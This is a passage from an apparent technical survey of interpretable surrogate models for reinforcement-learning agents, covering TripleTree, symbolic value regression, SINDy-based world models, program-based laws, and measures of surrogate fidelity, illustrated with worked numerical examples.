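The discount factor in the road environment is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its full weight (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Bewley and Lawry define the return as the discounted sum of rewards until the episode terminates, but they don't explain how they calculated it when an episode reached 100 steps without a crash. If they added up only the recorded rewards, every return in such an episode omits the rewards that would have come after step 100.

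Cutting off returns at the end of an episode affects the oscillating driver most, since it can continue indefinitely. Suppose it earns about 0.02 per step, so its true value is 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. A state at the start of an episode would get a return of 1.27, and the same state ten steps before the end would get 0.19. The tree can't separate these two records because time is not one of its features, so it would average them and the leaf's prediction would be too low.

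The missing rewards do limited damage, however, because the driver earns at most 0.1 per step. They can't exceed 10 in total, compared with 100 for a crash. The boundary between safe states and doomed ones should remain, but differences in value within the safe region could partly reflect when the records were made. The problem is smaller for a driver that heads straight for a wall. Starting at rest from one end, it reaches the other in fewer than 80 steps, so its episode ends before the limit.

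*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains a standard remedy. If the task itself has no time limit but an episode stops early, correct value estimates require "bootstrapping", which means adding the discounted estimated value of the last state. This would have been easy on the road, because dynamic programming produces a value for every grid cell along with the policy. Someone who has only an agent's records doesn't have these values. They can leave out the last steps of each unfinished episode, but with γ = 0.99 they would have to discard about 300 steps to reduce the weight of the missing rewards to 5%.

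### A high-scoring lander that favours one side

The second experiment used a simulated lunar lander with the same eight state variables as the later study of training histories. The agent controls a main engine and a side engine. It receives 100 points for landing safely in a marked zone, and loses 100 for a crash and a smaller amount for using fuel. Bewley and Lawry took the highest-scoring agent from Baselines Zoo, a public collection of trained agents. This agent is a neural network trained with the Soft Actor-Critic method.

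They recorded 100,000 time steps and grew a tree of up to 1,000 leaves with equal weights. They used the errors on separate validation records to select the tree with 450 leaves. None of its errors came close to zero, and state changes seemed the hardest to predict.

Eight-dimensional regions can't be drawn directly, so Bewley and Lawry offer two kinds of two-dimensional plot. A projection shows two variables and averages over the other six. At each point, it combines the predictions of all the leaves that cover those two values, giving more weight to leaves with more records there. They note that this assumes the records are spread almost evenly inside each leaf. A slice fixes the other six variables at chosen values and shows only the leaves it cuts through, so it involves no averaging but covers only one setting of those six variables.

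The projections showed that the tree predicted higher returns when the craft approached from the left, along a straighter path, even though the task is the same on both sides. Simulated paths from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, so the craft had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. The agent also corrected a tilt to one side directly but tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to the other. Bewley and Lawry concluded that the policy is "chronically asymmetric" despite its high reward.

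A policy-only surrogate would be unlikely to reveal this finding. An action tree might show that the side engine fires differently on the two sides, but not that the agent loses reward on one side or that the craft ends up outside the zone. The agent's total score wouldn't show these problems either, because it averages over both sides.

Bewley and Lawry say that the simulated paths confirm the asymmetry they saw in the projections, but both come from the same tree, whose errors were substantial. An error in a few large leaves could therefore affect both. A direct check would be to group the recorded episodes by the side from which the craft approached and compare their returns and landing points. They don't report such a check, although it would need only the 100,000 records they already had. The surrogate would still be useful for suggesting this comparison, since records with eight variables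 can be divided in many ways.

### Explanations in words

A tree can also explain single decisions in text. The simplest kind, a factual explanation, lists the boundaries of the leaf that contains the current state. For one state on the road, the explanation is that the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045.

A factual explanation can mislead when the tree predicts more than actions. TripleTree may have placed a boundary because the return changes there, even if the action stays the same. The car might therefore still accelerate to the right at a position of 1.4, although the explanation gives 1.32 as the limit.

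Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem by giving a change that would lead to a different action. The counterfactual for the same state is that the car would accelerate left if its speed were at least 0.045. To find this change, TripleTree finds the point nearest to the current state in every leaf with the other action. It keeps the points that alter the fewest variables and picks the closest of them, after scaling each variable by its range.

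TripleTree minimizes the number of variables changed before the size of the change, which keeps explanations short but can lead to a large change. Suppose the car is at position 1.3 with a speed of 0.022, and a leaf with the opposite action covers positions above 1.32 and speeds below 0.021. The car could enter that leaf with tiny changes to both position and speed. TripleTree would instead return a change to speed alone, raising it to 0.045, which is about 14 times as far away when each variable is scaled by its full range.

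The same method works for returns. In one state, the predicted return would fall to 0.3 or less if the car's position were at least 2.64 and its speed at least 0.024, that is, if the car were close to the right wall and moving towards it.

A temporal explanation gives the reason for a change between two recorded states. In the road example, the action switched from right to left because the position reached 1.48. Quoting the new state in full would be true but uninformative, so TripleTree looks for the smallest part of the change in state that was enough to switch the action. It also requires that every state in the box between the point reached by this partial change and the new state has the new action. Otherwise, the car could meet the stated condition without changing its action.

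The two states in this example can't be successive, although Bewley and Lawry present them that way. A car at 1.32 with a speed of 0.045 would need about four steps to reach 1.48. A larger limitation is that they had implemented the search only for tasks with two state variables, so they give no temporal explanations for the lander. They suggest that several such explanations, joined by "then", could describe a longer stretch of behavior.

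### Simulated paths

TripleTree can also construct a path between two chosen leaves. It first finds the most probable sequence of leaves using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best route through a network. Suppose the agent goes from the start to leaf B with probability 0.6 and to leaf D with probability 0.4, then reaches the goal from B with probability 0.5 and from D with probability 0.9. The algorithm chooses the route through D because its probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the route through B.

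It then draws a line through these leaves, with one straight segment in each, and shifts the corners along the leaf boundaries until the segments match the directions of the predicted state changes as closely as possible. On the lander, Bewley and Lawry plotted many such paths together and made the more probable ones darker. One of these plots showed the overshoot after a tilt. They found the method reliable but rather slow, and it sometimes settled on a locally optimal line instead of the best one. The paths don't show timing because the method doesn't use the stored lengths of stay.

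Bewley and Lawry say that these simulated paths are realistic given the agent's policy, even though they may never have occurred in the records. They are realistic only if the leaves have the Markov property. Otherwise the algorithm may join the start of one real journey to the end of another and draw a path that the agent would never take. A reader can test a simulated path by searching the records for the same sequence of leaves. If the records often contain the first half of the sequence but never the whole sequence, the path is probably an artefact.

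The search can also find no path. It is safer to treat this as information about the records than about the agent's limits, because the tree would also lack a rare move that the agent could make but didn't make during recording. Bewley and Lawry count it as valuable information about which states the agent can't reach.

### Curved boundaries and unreadable features

On the road, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/0.002 to stop, so it can avoid a wall 1.25 units away only at a speed of 0.05 or less, and one 0.31 units away only at 0.025 or less. The boundary between safety and an unavoidable crash is a curve, and the return drops steeply across it for the driver that loses 100 points at either wall. Every leaf of a TripleTree is a box, so the tree must approximate the curve with a staircase. This helps explain why Bewley and Lawry used 200 leaves for a task with two variables.

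The safe states on one side of that curve form a convex region, which could be a single concept in Gärdenfors's theory. A person would describe it as the states in which the car can still stop. The tree can only use boxes, which are one kind of convex region, so it breaks this concept into many pieces. Bewley and colleagues considered other shapes for their later abstraction method but warned that these might make the regions harder to interpret.

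TripleTree needs more leaves because it stores only a single average per leaf. The car's change in position at each step is its speed, which a linear formula could express in one leaf, but TripleTree has to cut the speed into many narrow bands. Linear formulas like those in the Linear Model U-Tree might shrink a TripleTree considerably, though each leaf would take longer to read because it would need one formula for the return and another for every state variable.

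More leaves would not have solved the lander's prediction errors, since Bewley and Lawry had grown the tree to 1,000 leaves before choosing the version with 450. More records or better features might have helped. The method needs state variables with plain meanings, so it doesn't work directly on an agent that acts on camera images. For ways to find readable features, Bewley and Lawry refer to their earlier paper with Arthur Richards, *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020). In that paper, the three tried to recover the agent's representation of the state along with its policy, but their tree predicted only actions.

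### What came after TripleTree

The clearest continuation is Bewley's own research, which stopped combining the three labels in one tree. Contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction kept the movement between regions and dropped both actions and rewards. In the second half of his doctoral thesis, Bewley used trees as reward functions for training agents and tested them on four benchmark tasks and on aircraft handling. Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* learns such a tree from people's preferences. That tree specifies what an agent should aim for, whereas a TripleTree describes what an existing agent does and the rewards it earns. The thesis also lists as future work tree-growing methods that scale better and come closer to optimal trees, and both improvements would help with the lander's 450 leaves.

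*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, takes a different approach to representing time in decision trees. It trains trees that output several actions in a row, so a reader can see what the agent plans to do over the next few steps. These trees are the agents themselves rather than surrogates for a neural network, and they output only actions, not the resulting returns or state changes. The paper suggests extending the method with a value function that covers several successive states.

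## Equations and programs in place of trees

TripleTree needed many leaves for the car on the straight road, although two short equations describe the car's motion between the walls. Formulas and short programs can express such patterns directly, and researchers have used them to model both values and dynamics. But most wanted a model for training a new agent or planning for it, rather than an explanation of an agent they already had.

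### Searching for a value formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data, without fixing the formula's shape in advance. It often relies on genetic programming, which alters parts of candidate formulas at random and keeps the ones that fit best. Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find value functions of the form

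V(s) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a small formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes and one smooth function that contains a square root. Genetic programming evolves the φ's, and least squares sets the weights β. The user limits the number of φ's and their nesting depth.

The method needs a model of the environment, such as a simulator, that gives the next state and reward for several actions in each sampled state. It looks for the value function of the best possible policy, which satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

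V(s) = max [r + γV(s′)], where the maximum is over the available actions

The gap between the two sides is called the Bellman error. Kubalík and colleagues tried three ways to reduce it:

- The direct method scores each candidate formula by its own Bellman error. The formula appears on both sides of the equation, so any change to it also moves the target.
- Symbolic value iteration works in rounds. It computes the right-hand side with the formula from the previous round, which gives the search fixed numbers to fit.
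- Symbolic policy iteration uses the previous formula to pick the best action in each state. It then searches for a formula that makes V(s) − γV(s′) equal to the reward for that action.

In value iteration on the four-state corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a starting value of 0 everywhere, the first targets are the four rewards, 1, 7, 1 and 1. The second targets are 7.3, 7.9, 1.9 and 1, and by the fourth round the targets equal the true values of 8.84, 8.71, 1.9 and 1. The symbolic version fits a formula to each set of targets before the next round begins, so a poor fit in one round distorts the targets in the next.

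None of these methods imitates an existing agent. The formula estimates how well the best policy would do, which may be far from what a weaker agent achieves. In principle, policy iteration could use a given agent's actions instead of the best ones to produce a formula for that agent's value, but Kubalík and colleagues did not test this. They cite earlier research that used genetic programming to fit formulas to existing value functions, which is closer to building a surrogate.

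### Results on four control problems

The simplest test was to bring an electric motor with friction to a set speed. The others used a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one push, a two-link pendulum, and a steel ball that two electromagnets move along a rail. Kubalík and colleagues ran each method 30 times with each of two genetic programming algorithms, SNGP and MGGP. The table shows how many runs found a formula that reached the goal from every starting state tested, with the SNGP count first in each cell and the MGGP count second.

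| | State variables | Direct | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 1 | 11, 0 | 22, 28 | 30, 30 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0, 0 | 27, 17 | 28, 29 |
| Two-link pendulum | 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Ball on a rail | 2 | 27, 5 | 30, 16 | 30, 4 |

The two iterative methods work well on the pendulum, where the direct method always fails. The direct method does much better on the ball, at least with SNGP. Kubalík and colleagues explain that a rough value function is enough to control the ball, whereas the pendulum needs precise values in certain regions.

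The two-link pendulum was hard for every method. The baseline, a standard numerical approximation, also succeeded from only 3 of the 13 starting states. A single run of the symbolic search took around 24 hours. The training states came from a regular grid with 11 points per variable, which gives 14,641 states for four variables but would give more than 214 million for eight.

A low Bellman error did not guarantee good control. On the motor, SNGP's direct method reached a median error of 0.3, yet its median run never found a formula that worked from any starting state. Value iteration had a median error of 2.6 and always succeeded. This may be because adding a constant to every value changes the error but not the decisions. With γ = 0.95, as in these tests, raising every value by 50 would change the error by 2.5 without changing the ranking of the actions.

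Kubalík and colleagues describe their formulas as compact and human-readable. Their printed formula for the pendulum has 100 parameters, which is compact compared with 961 for the numerical baseline and 122,101 for a deep network. But it is hard to read because it contains sixth powers and nested square roots, and its large terms nearly cancel. For a pendulum at rest in the upright position, where the true value is 0, the formula gives about −1, a difference that rounding in the coefficients could explain. The main contributions to that −1 are −18.3, −14.5, 11.2 and 23, none of which can be interpreted on its own. The formula's practical advantage is that it is smooth and easy to differentiate, which helps with mathematical analysis of the controlled system.

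### How SINDy finds an equation

Equations are often easier to read when they describe dynamics, because physical laws tend to have few terms. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced a method that relies on this tendency, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), in 2016.

The pendulum is a useful example because Kubalík and colleagues give its exact equations. Let α be its angle from upright in radians, ω its angular velocity, and u the motor voltage. With their constants, the equations are

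dα/dt = ω

dω/dt = 118.6 sin α − 1.60 ω + 29.5 u

The three terms in the second equation are gravity, resistance to motion and the push of the motor.

Suppose that a researcher has noisy records of α, ω and u but doesn't know the equations. The researcher first chooses a library of candidate terms, then calculates every term for every record and estimates dω/dt from successive velocities. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of terms that best matches those estimates. SINDy then deletes the terms whose coefficients are smaller than a threshold, repeats the regression with the rest, and continues until no small coefficients remain. With invented but realistic noise and a threshold of 1, the results might look like this:

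| Candidate term | First regression | After deletion and refitting | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.4 | – | 0 |
| α | −0.7 | – | 0 |
| ω | −1.52 | −1.61 | −1.60 |
| u | 29.1 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| sin α | 119.3 | 118.5 | 118.6 |
| cos α | −0.5 | – | 0 |
| αω | 0.2 | – | 0 |

A threshold of 2 would also have deleted the resistance term, and the model would describe a pendulum that swings forever. The choice of units also affects which terms the threshold deletes. If the records gave the voltage in millivolts, the motor's coefficient would be 0.0295, and a threshold of 1 would delete the motor's term. Scaling the data first avoids this problem.

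The library has to contain the right terms. Without sin α, the regression would have to approximate it with other candidates, such as powers of α. Near the upright position, α − α³/6 is very close to sin α, but at the bottom of the swing, where gravity causes no angular acceleration, it predicts about −240 radians per second squared. Fitting a cubic to records from the whole circle would spread this error out, but no cubic could remove it.

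The records also need enough variety. If an agent always applied a voltage of −5α, the columns for α and u would be multiples of each other, and no regression could separate their effects. This is the usual problem with closed-loop data, and adding some random actions fixes it.

### What a reader can work out from the pendulum equation

A reader can use the second equation to work out facts that nobody recorded, such as where the motor can hold the pendulum still. The motor is limited to 2 volts, so it can contribute an acceleration of at most 59. The acceleration from gravity exceeds that once sin α passes about 0.5, so the motor can do this only within about 30 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down.

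The equation also shows which policies can balance the pendulum. Close to upright, sin α is nearly α. If the agent applies a voltage of −3α, the combined acceleration from gravity and the motor is 118.6α − 88.5α = 30.1α, which has the same sign as the angle, so the pendulum falls. With a voltage of −5α, the total is −28.9α and the pendulum returns to upright. A policy of this form therefore needs a gain of at least about 4 volts per radian. Unlike a closed-loop Markov chain, the SINDy equation has the action as a separate variable, so a reader can substitute any policy for it.

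### SINDy-RL on a cart-pole and a swimmer

In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) used such equations to train agents with less real experience. Their first task was a harder version of Cart Pole in which the pole starts hanging down and the cart must swing it up before balancing it. The method records 8,000 time steps of random actions and fits 20 SINDy models to different samples of the data. It takes the median of each coefficient across the models to reduce sensitivity to noise. It then trains a neural network policy in a simulation that uses the learned equations, runs the policy in the real environment for 1,000 steps, refits the equations and repeats. Between refits, the policy trains on about 160,000 simulated steps.

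The agents learned the task with about 100 times fewer real interactions than agents trained directly in the environment with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Two methods that used neural networks as the learned model did much worse on a similar amount of data. Zolman and colleagues suspect that these networks would have caught up if given far more data. Linear equations also failed, because they cannot describe both the hanging and upright positions.

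The final equations for the cart's velocity v and the pole's angular velocity ω at the next step are

v′ = 0.998v + 0.063u + 0.032u cos²θ + 0.030u sin²θ

ω′ = ω + 0.148 sin θ − 0.142u cos θ + 0.005xu − 0.007x²u + 0.004xu cos θ

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle from upright, and u is the force on the cart. The second equation begins with familiar physics. Gravity pulls the pole further over (0.148 sin θ), and pushing the cart one way tips the pole the other way (−0.142u cos θ). The last three terms make the pole's response depend on the cart's position, which should not happen on a uniform rail, so they are probably fitting errors.

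The equation for the cart is also misleading. Its three force terms amount to a single push of between 0.093u and 0.095u, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. It also has no term for the swinging pole pulling on the cart. Zolman and colleagues acknowledge that their library cannot express the true dynamics, which involve a division. The agent still learned to balance the pole, and a reader who knows some mechanics can find the errors in a few minutes, which would be impossible with a neural network model.

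They also fitted a cubic polynomial to the trained policy as a policy-only surrogate. It has at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters, and its median return was within about 1% of the network's. After further training had made the network unstable near the upright position, a polynomial fitted to it was stable and had a median return about 20% higher than the network's. This is useful if the goal is a better controller, but as an explanation of the network the surrogate has the fault that Bewley warned about in 2020, because it hides the instability.

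The second task was a swimmer with three segments and eight state variables. Its reward is the forward speed of its body, which is not one of those variables, so the method also had to learn a formula for the reward. The formula was close to 0.9 times the forward speed of the front tip, plus two small corrections. Zolman and colleagues trained 20 agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst quarter with altered copies of the best. The best agent trained in the learned equations scored nearly 30% higher than the best from a similar group trained in the real environment, with 50 times fewer real samples. PPO is known to struggle on this swimmer, so the baseline was not strong.

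### Two failures on cylinder flow

In the third task, fluid flows past a cylinder, and the agent rotates the cylinder to reduce its drag. The agent observes only the lift force and its rate of change. Collecting the experience for one policy update took over four hours in the simulator and 12 seconds with the learned equations. After 4,600 real interactions, one agent reduced drag by 8.7%, almost as much as the 8.9% that the best PPO agent achieved after 100,000.

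The polynomial surrogate of that agent's policy reduced drag by only 3.7%. The network had learned to rotate the cylinder as hard as possible in one direction or the other, switching within a very thin band of states. A cubic polynomial can't switch that sharply. For a rule that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, the cubic with the lowest squared error over inputs from −1 to 1 gives only 0.28 at 0.1 and first reaches 1 at about 0.41. The surrogate therefore rotated the cylinder too weakly in a wide band of states where the network rotated it at full strength.

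The weak pushes led to a second error by taking the flow into states outside the repeating cycle that supplied most of the training data. The 20 polynomials in the ensemble disagreed strongly there, and the surrogate had difficulty getting back to the cycle. Zolman and colleagues suggest sampling more widely when fitting the polynomial. A tree would represent the switch itself more easily, since a single cut can separate full force in one direction from full force in the other if the boundary is parallel to an axis.

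The other failure is that the worst quarter of the 20 neural-network agents trained in the learned equations did poorly, although the best half eventually beat the best PPO agent and some reduced drag by 11%. Zolman and colleagues attribute this to the learned dynamics, which can quickly diverge from the real flow, especially early in training. The agent then earns rewards in states that the real fluid would never reach. If its network also starts from unlucky initial weights, it may never recover. They expect that training a group of agents and discarding the worst ones, as for the swimmer, would help.

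Hidden information may also have contributed. The cylinder's rotation speed affects what happens next but is not observed, so two situations with the same lift can develop differently. This breaks the Markov property in the same way that grouping states into regions does.

### Surrogates from 75 transitions

Dixit, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Less*, used SINDy with even less data, fitting equations to 75 transitions from Mountain Car and 1,000 from the lunar lander. The data for each game came from a single episode in which 20% of the actions were random. Correlations between predicted and actual values were at least 0.989 for every variable. Agents trained on the learned equations performed similarly to agents trained in the original games, after 65,075 steps instead of 100,000 on Mountain Car and 801,000 instead of 1,000,000 on the lander.

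These figures understate how much experience the method required, because they exclude the experience used to train the agents that collected the data. The omission matters to anyone who doesn't already have a trained agent for the environment they want to model.

High correlations are also easy to obtain when a variable changes slowly, since a model that always predicted "no change" would score well. The mean squared error for Mountain Car's position is 0.00072, or a typical error of 0.027. If this is the error per step in the game's own units, it is more than a third of the car's maximum speed of 0.07 per step. Small errors can also accumulate over many steps and distort the values, although there are bounds on the distortion.

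On Mountain Car, adding trigonometric terms to a library of polynomials reduced the error from 0.0053 to 0.0000031, presumably because the slope of the hill in this game is a cosine. On the lander, trigonometric terms made almost no difference, perhaps because a trained lander stays close enough to upright for polynomials to approximate the sine and cosine of its angle, on which its thrust depends.

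### Laws written as programs

Equations suit quantities that change smoothly, but many environments have rules such as "a pickaxe is needed to mine stone", which programs can express. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), Khan, Prasad and colleagues introduced OneLife, which learns a program for an environment from a single episode. They tested it on a version of Crafter, a survival game with crafting, combat and creatures that move at random.

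One language model explores the game with no knowledge of its specific rules. For each change that occurs between one state and the next, a language model then writes a candidate law in Python. A law has a condition that determines when it applies and an effect that gives probabilities for one small part of the next state, such as a zombie's position. Many of the candidates are wrong, so OneLife gives each law a weight and adjusts the weights to make the recorded changes as probable as possible. For any part of the state, it combines the laws that apply:

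probability of an outcome ∝ product of (each law's probability for it)^weight

Suppose one law with a weight of 1 gives a zombie a probability of 0.8 of moving left and 0.2 of moving right. A second law, with a weight of 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.8 × 0.4^0.5 = 0.51 for left and 0.2 × 0.6^0.5 = 0.15 for right, so the combined probability of moving left is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.15) = 0.77. If the second law's weight fell to zero, the probability of moving left would be 0.8.

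Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife's program could distinguish the true next state from 6 to 10 altered versions that break the game's rules. It ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for the weighting method of an earlier system, PoE-World, and 8.5% for random guessing. OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios. An older approach that assumes a deterministic world never ranked the true state first.

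The improvement is clear, but the program still ranked the true state first less than one time in five. It did better in a planning test. Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad plan for each of three tasks and simulated both in the learned program, and the simulations favored the better plan every time. The sample is small, though, and the bad plans were clearly inferior, such as one that tried to mine stone without a pickaxe.

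Each law is a short piece of code that a reader can check separately. Predictions are harder to follow when several weighted laws affect the same part of the state. OneLife also assumes that the parts of the next state are independent given the current state and action. If the delivery robot on the icy bridge carried a parcel, the program could learn that each gets across with probability 0.6. It would then give a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the robot getting across while its parcel ends up in the river. Ruling this out would require a single law covering both.

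### Rules supplied by people

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, instead write the complete transition rules by hand in a temporal logic and train a neural network only to recognise the things that the rules mention. Under one rule, an agent that moves right will be in the next cell at the next step if that cell has no wall. The network receives an image of a grid world and estimates the degree to which statements such as "there is lava in this cell" are true.

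For each training episode, the network receives only a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and no labels for individual cells. The rules supply the rest of the training signal. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right must be a wall. The network recognised objects almost perfectly, even with only 50 training episodes.

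The system processes the first image and then plans using only its rules. Andreoni and colleagues tested it on puzzles in which the agent slides across ice until it hits something, allowing only as many moves as the shortest solution needs. Their best planner solved every puzzle, while a purely neural world model solved 3.6%. After someone replaced the relevant rules, the system could also handle a door that opens and closes at every step, without further training of the network.

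The symbolic model did not learn its dynamics, so the comparison does not show that symbolic models learn dynamics better. The model's predictions stay correct over long sequences because its rules are exact and the worlds are deterministic. Andreoni and colleagues list the need for complete knowledge, determinism and full visibility as limitations. The result is most relevant to agents that act on images. TripleTree and SINDy cannot work directly from images because they need meaningful state variables, and the result suggests that known rules can help a network learn to produce such variables.

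### Sparse codes and piecewise dynamics

Another approach keeps the whole model neural but changes how it represents a state. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers, along with a predictor that forecasts the next list from the current one and the action. Training pushes many of the numbers to exactly zero. "Sparse" here refers to these zeros, rather than to an equation with few terms as in SINDy.

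They motivate the method with a theorem about an extreme case. Divide the state space into N cells and represent a state by a list of N numbers, with a 1 for the cell that contains it and 0 for all the others. For each action, a table that says which cell leads to which then predicts the next state, and this prediction is linear in the list. In other words, the list identifies an abstract state, as in the transition graphs, except that each action has its own table. The one-step error is at most

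(√d / 2) (L + 1) N^(−1/d)

Here d is the number of state variables, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and L limits how fast nearby states can move apart. With L = 1 and two variables, 100 cells guarantee an error of at most 0.14. With eight variables, the same guarantee requires 20⁸ cells, or about 26 billion. Kuang and colleagues therefore allow many numbers in the list to be above zero at once, which makes the list far shorter but loses the guarantee.

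In the PushT task, an agent pushes an object into place. With predictors of medium complexity, sparse lists raised the success rate of planning by up to 57 percentage points over dense ones. The two did about equally well with the most complex predictors, and both failed with the simplest linear predictor. Sparsity therefore made the dynamics easier to predict without making them linear.

The result most relevant to explanation comes from an environment whose dynamics differ between zones. The current zone could be identified as accurately from which numbers in the list were above zero as from the full list, while the sizes of the numbers were better for identifying the agent's position. This held even when the images gave no sign of the zones. Such a list resembles a tree with formulas in its leaves, where the leaf identifies the regime and the formula describes the details within it.

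The numbers are unlabeled, however, and the researchers could match them to zones only because they already knew the zones. The pattern of which numbers are above zero also doesn't always correspond to what matters physically. In a task with a robot gripper and a cube, changes in the pattern initially followed the gripper's movement (a correlation of 0.87) and were almost unrelated to whether it was touching the cube (0.05). Adding a training term that made the pattern steadier over time raised the correlation with contact to 0.61. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent would not know which version to trust.

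### Whether the dynamics are sparse

SINDy assumes that a few terms from the library are enough to describe the dynamics. Zolman and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the governing equations of most physical systems have relatively few terms. But SINDy needs a formula for each variable's rate of change, and the governing equations are often not in that form.

The two-link pendulum is an example. Its equations of motion fill a few lines, but both accelerations appear in both equations. Solving for either one means dividing by an expression proportional to 1 − 0.22 cos²β, where β is the angle between the links and the 0.22 follows from the lengths and masses that Kubalík and colleagues used. No finite sum of polynomials and sines equals the result exactly. A few terms approximate the division well, since 1/(1 − 0.22 cos²β) is close to 1 + 0.22 cos²β + 0.05 cos⁴β, but multiplying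 every other term in the equation by this series makes the equation much longer. An extension called SINDy-PI can fit equations that involve such divisions, but it requires solving a harder optimisation problem, and Zolman and colleagues did not use it.

Contact causes a different problem, because a lander in flight and a lander with one leg on the ground obey different equations, and a single equation for both would need terms that switch on and off. Zolman and colleagues avoided this in the swimmer by keeping its joints away from their limits, where the dynamics would have become piecewise. The zones in Kuang and colleagues' experiment suggest that dynamics can at least be simple within each regime, even if no short equation covers them all.

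Successful training in a sparse model does not show that the true dynamics are sparse. The cart-pole agent succeeded although its library could not represent the true dynamics, so a good score shows only that the approximation was adequate for that task. The polynomial policies were not sparse at all, even though the fitting procedure favoured deleting terms. A more direct test would be to fit models with increasing numbers of terms to the same records and measure their errors on new records. If the dynamics are sparse in the chosen library, the error should stop falling after a few terms. The Mountain Car and lander results compare types of terms, but not how many terms the models need.

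Sparsity also depends on the variables. The pendulum's gravity term is a single sine of the angle, but approximating it with a polynomial takes many terms. If the data contained the height and sideways position of the pendulum's tip instead of the angle, gravity's effect would be linear in the sideways position. A claim that an environment has sparse dynamics is therefore incomplete without the variables and the library of candidate functions.

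### What each form assumes and where it is readable

| | What it assumes | Where people can read it | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Numerical variables, and a library or set of functions that fits the pattern | Everywhere at once, if it has few terms with a physical meaning | Sudden switches, contact, and states far from the data |
| Program | A state made of named objects, and a person or language model that can write the right rules | One rule at a time | Several uncertain rules that affect the same thing |
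| Tree | Variables with plain meanings, and regions in which one prediction is good enough | One path at a time, or the whole tree if it is small | Steady slopes and diagonal or curved boundaries |

A tree assumes the least about the shape of the pattern, so it is the safest choice for an unfamiliar agent. Its predictions are also less badly wrong outside the data it was fitted to, because a constant leaf can only repeat an average, while a polynomial can give an absurdly large answer. The drawback of a tree is its size, as in the example of the car on the road.

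An equation suits that car's returns less well when the car loses 100 points for hitting a wall. A smooth formula would blur the steep drop where the car can no longer stop in time, just as the cubic blurred the cylinder's switch. A tree that could split on the stopping distance would need only one split at each wall, with a simple formula for the return on either side. The Linear Model U-Tree combines splits with formulas, but it splits only on the variables it is given, so someone would first have to work out that the stopping distance matters.

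## How faithful a surrogate is, and what that guarantees

Researchers usually report one or two numbers to show that a surrogate is good, such as the share of states in which a tree picks the agent's action or the score the tree earns when it plays. These measure different things, and one can rise while the other falls.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The problem predates deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers who extracted if-then rules from neural network classifiers commonly judged the rules by four criteria. Fidelity was the share of test cases in which the rules agreed with the network, and accuracy was the share that the rules classified correctly. Consistency meant that rules from different training sessions gave the same answers. Comprehensibility depended on the number and length of the rules. Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy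 conflict whenever the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly. Rules that copy it perfectly have a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of 90%, because they repeat its ten errors. Each error the rules correct raises their accuracy by one percentage point and lowers their fidelity by the same amount, so rules that get every case right have a fidelity of 90%.

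Zhou proposed dropping one criterion, depending on the purpose. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool for finding the rules. If the goal is to understand the network, accuracy is the criterion to ignore, and it is even undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, since they can't then show how it actually works.

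### Measures for surrogates of agents

Bewley extended the dilemma to reinforcement learning in 2020, in the paper that separated trees meant to replace an agent from trees meant to explain it. The problem is harder with agents for two reasons. First, there are no labels giving the correct action for every state, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is the average return. Second, a surrogate's actions determine which states it meets next, so a few wrong actions can take it to states the agent never visits. Its fidelity therefore depends on whether the researcher tests it on the agent's states or its own.

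| Measure | What it compares | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the agent's states | Outputs in the states the agent visits | Understanding the agent |
| Fidelity on the surrogate's states | Outputs in the states the surrogate reaches when it plays | Training a replacement |
| Fidelity on chosen states | Outputs in states that bear on one question, such as those just before a crash | Understanding one part of the agent's behavior |
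| Play performance | The surrogate's average return, with no reference to the agent | Replacing the agent |
| Gap in average return | The average returns of surrogate and agent | Replacing the agent with one that does equally well |
| Gap in visited states and actions | How often each one visits each state and takes each action there | Imitating the agent's behavior as a whole |

Bewley recommends judging a surrogate by play performance if it will replace the agent, and by some form of fidelity if it will explain the agent, measured by default on the states the agent visits. The gap in visited states and actions is the strictest measure. If it is zero, the surrogate has the same policy as the agent in every state they visit, so it also has perfect fidelity there and the same return. However, a small tree will rarely reach zero, and narrowing the gap need not improve either fidelity or return.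 The gap in average return is the weakest guide to behavior, since two very different policies can earn the same return.

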